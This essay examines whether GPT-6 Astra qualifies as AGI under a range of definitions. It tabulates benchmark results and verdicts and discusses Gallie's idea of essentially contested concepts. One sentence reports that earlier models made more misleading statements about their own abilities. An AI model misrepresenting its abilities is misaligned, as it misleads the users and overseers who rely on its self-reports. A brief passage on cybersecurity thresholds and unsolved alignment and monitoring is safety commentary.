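The pattern partly supports Marcus, since Astra is nearly perfect at mathematics and fails most of the professional tasks. Programming fits his argument less well, because programs are also easy to check but Astra scores much lower on them than on mathematics. However, the tests may differ in difficulty, so scores of 41% on one and 58% on another do not show that Astra is worse at the first kind of work.

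None of these figures comes with a human score. Astra has many gaps on AutomationBench if trained office workers would complete 95% of it, but may have none if they would complete only 40%. The OSWorld figure also includes credit for partly finished tasks, and an employer may have little use for a form that is 70% complete.

Astra did not lead on every combined measure. It scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which merges several benchmarks into one number, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and Claude Opus 5 at 63.1. Anyone who judged AGI by that index had more reason to consider Claude Fable 5.1 than Astra.

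Reliability is another weak point. An essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026), says that the model can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. METR's 80% figure for the older Mythos preview was longer, at 3.1 hours, so the two estimates may come from different tasks.

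Those two numbers contain a hint about the kind of failure involved. If Astra had the same small chance of going wrong in every minute of work, a success rate of 80% at 70 minutes would fall to 50% after

$$70 \times \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8} \approx 217 \text{ minutes}$$

or about 3.6 hours. The reported figure is 12. Success therefore falls more slowly than steady bad luck would produce, which suggests that some fairly short tasks defeat the model while many much longer ones do not. An adversarial searcher would want to know what those short tasks have in common.

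### The verdicts

In the table below, "not tested" means that nobody appears to have published results from the test the definition requires. "Failed" means that a system was tested and fell short. "Undecided" means that there is relevant evidence but no agreed way to decide from it whether the system meets the definition.

| Definition | Evidence | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
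| Adversarial search | Nearly perfect on the ARC-AGI-3 games with its own memory features, 62.7% without them | Failed without those features; with them, not tested beyond the games | A long search by skilled critics with full access, and human results on whatever Astra fails |
| Adversarial Turing test | Only short chats, with earlier GPT models | Not tested | Two hours of conversation, with experts as judges and as human participants |
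| Metaculus, "weakly general" | The exam items are probably within reach | Not tested as a whole | The Turing test and Montezuma's Revenge, both by the same system |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | The exam items are probably within reach | Not tested as a whole | The two-hour Turing test and the model Ferrari |
| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Progress on games and formal proofs; Marcus counts no successes | Undecided | A ruling by the panel that AI can do at least eight |
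| Average score over ten abilities | 57% for GPT-5, an earlier model | Not tested | A score for Astra, and full marks in every ability |
| OpenAI's charter, most valuable work | 41.4% on AutomationBench, 22.9% on professional spreadsheets | Undecided | An agreed sample of jobs, with human results |
| World output up by 15% in a year | No such growth | Failed so far | The growth |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Built its own tools and learned during the games | Met, according to Forrester | A judge other than Forrester |
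| Open-ended use of language | Language models since before 2023 | Met, though not first by Astra | Agreement that this is enough |

The failure in the first row comes from Astra's runs without its provider's memory features. ARC Prize found 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved both with and without those features, out of 480 if it played all 80 games at all six settings. Astra scored nearly full marks at every setting with the features, so without them it must have left many games unfinished that ordinary people could finish. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those minimal conditions. The human players kept their own memories, though, so Astra failed only under a handicap that they didn't have.

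Walsh is probably right that a proper search would find other gaps. The AutomationBench and spreadsheet results suggest that ordinary office work is a good place to start looking. Honesty could count against Astra in the conversation test, since OpenAI reports that the model makes far fewer misleading statements about its own abilities than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Under the definition that averages scores over ten abilities, whether Astra qualifies as AGI could depend on whether a grader counts notes as long-term memory. OpenAI lets Astra keep notes in Codex and search its earlier work when its context window fills up. Astra may earn most of the ten points that GPT-5 lost for memory storage if the grader counts this, but it cannot qualify otherwise.

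Marcus's count of zero on his own list looks too low as a prediction of the panel's decision. Before Astra's release, Davis wrote that converting human proofs into formal ones did "not seem close to being solved", and within weeks Astra had formalised a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. That is strong evidence of progress, though the bet requires 20 proofs out of 20. The ARC-AGI-3 games are relevant to the task about learning new video games, and the Navier–Stokes proof itself might count as a great scientific discovery. Even if the panel accepted all three, AI would need five more tasks.

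Evidence about paid work is mixed. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to add staff, and a finding that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected. It also describes an AI that ran a San Francisco shop, fell behind on the rent, approved leave without much thought and lost $62,000 in four months. The essay appeared a week after Astra's launch, so most of the shop's losses must have occurred under earlier models.

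### Several systems and later models

Combining the best results from different models would overstate the abilities of any single system. The Navier–Stokes proof came from the unreleased OpenAI model, the best results on academic questions came from Fable 5.1, and the best results on professional spreadsheets came from Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A famous Turing test result came from GPT-4.5.

Whether such pooling is legitimate depends on the definition. Both Metaculus questions and the ten-ability score rule it out, an economic threshold allows it, and the Marcus–Brundage bet falls in between. Even with pooling, the best spreadsheet score is below 40%, so it would still be unclear whether the economic threshold had been met.

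Models released since September score higher, but the verdicts haven't changed. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both beat Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games without their providers' memory features, but still fell well short of full marks, so the one clear failure remains, though by a smaller margin. Nobody appears to have published a long adversarial Turing test or a ten-ability score for either model, and higher game scores can't replace the missing panel, judges or sample of jobs.

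### Keeping one definition

If everyone used a single definition of AGI, fixed in advance, a claim that AGI had arrived could be shown to be wrong. Forecasters could score predictions against that definition, journalists could check press releases against it, and companies could not choose a standard after seeing their results.

The consultancy Forrester published its criteria for AGI in August 2025, before Astra existed, and applied them 13 months later. It found that Astra could build tools, learn within one session, and just about collaborate by asking people to clarify their goals. It therefore declared that AGI had arrived but was "barely competent". Because the criteria and findings are explicit, someone who disagrees can see which step to dispute.

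Forrester's first stage requires a system to act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system that is good in one domain is narrow by almost any other standard, and OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous. A system can therefore meet Forrester's definition but fail OpenAI's because it is limited to one domain and closely supervised. Forrester also says that this stage came a year earlier than anybody had thought remotely possible, although its own forecast range began in 2026.

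The larger difficulty is choosing which definition to use. According to Huxiu, OpenAI is interested in economic value, Chollet in efficient learning, Google DeepMind in a profile of abilities and Anthropic in faster research. An employer has no reason to adopt the standard of a researcher who studies learning. Forecasters can handle these differences more easily than headline writers, because a forecasting site can keep several questions open and settle each by its own rules.

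### Stating the definition with every claim

Aguilera Briones thinks the search for one true definition is a mistake. In a June 2026 paper, he borrows the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an *essentially contested concept*, a term whose correct use competent people will keep disputing because it combines description with a value judgement. Such terms are found in art, politics and morality. For example, two people can agree about everything a government does and still disagree about whether it is just.

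"General intelligence" has several of the features Gallie described. Calling something intelligent is partly praise, the idea has many components, new cases keep changing how people apply it, and each side knows that others use it differently. Aguilera Briones does not claim a complete fit, and he leaves open whether the parties share an agreed example of what they are arguing about, which Gallie required. His argument needs only the prediction that more evidence about what AI can do will not end the dispute.

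Events in September 2026 largely fit that prediction. Marcus, Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel disagreed about whether winning games, mastering language or having a creative spark is what counts as AGI, not about how many games Astra had won. Aguilera Briones similarly describes three leading definitions as "three quantities" rather than three estimates of one quantity.

He proposes to score each definition on five criteria and then ask who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, which outsiders can verify this, and who may change the definition. He tried the method on the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim qualified only under a definition based on task performance. It did not qualify under definitions based on levels of ability, human psychology or efficient learning, and it could not be judged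 under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. This demonstrates the method more than it tests it, since he chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025.

His questions expose several problems with Huang's post. Huang offered no definition, his company stood to gain, nobody certified the result, and the outside body that had tested Astra said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The questions are less damaging to Forrester, which wrote down its criteria but certified the result itself.

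Huxiu draws the opposite conclusion from the disagreement. It counts six prominent evaluations that point to six different conclusions, and three OpenAI executives who gave three different accounts of the company's progress. It argues that the dispute would have disappeared if AI had crossed the threshold, so AGI has not arrived. This would be a good argument if everyone used the adversarial definition, because a system with no gaps would leave sceptics with no failures to cite. But it does not work for other definitions. Bach, for example, would still deny that a system which had read the whole internet was truly intelligent, however many jobs it could do.

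Stating the definition each time gives people a claim they can check, even though "Astra meets Forrester's criteria for stage-one AGI" is a much duller sentence than "AGI has arrived". Speakers can still pick whichever definition suits them, and readers may remember only the acronym.

### Retiring the term

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. Aguilera Briones observes that OpenAI questions the term's usefulness while raising money on the promise of building AGI, though Altman could still be right.

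The best argument for dropping the term "AGI" is that the most important decisions about Astra did not depend on it. OpenAI's safety rules set a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in this category. Axios reports that the company slowed the release for more safety testing and restricted the strongest capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution because no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed, a reason that applies whether or not Astra counts as AGI.

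Narrow milestones can also reveal changes that people miss when they argue about AGI. Astra was the first OpenAI model for which earlier models did a significant share of the training supervision. Siegler thinks that if AI keeps taking over such work, and does so faster, this will matter far more than a declaration of AGI. A laboratory can measure how much of its research AI does, and outsiders can ask to see the figures.

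A list of separate milestones doesn't show whether one system can do many kinds of work. If one system passed a cybersecurity threshold, another a research threshold and a third an office-work threshold, the list would look the same as if a single system had passed all three. But the single system could move from one kind of work to another without waiting for people to connect the parts, and would probably cope better with work not on the list. People would still need a word for such a system, and would soon be arguing about how many kinds of work it had to cover.
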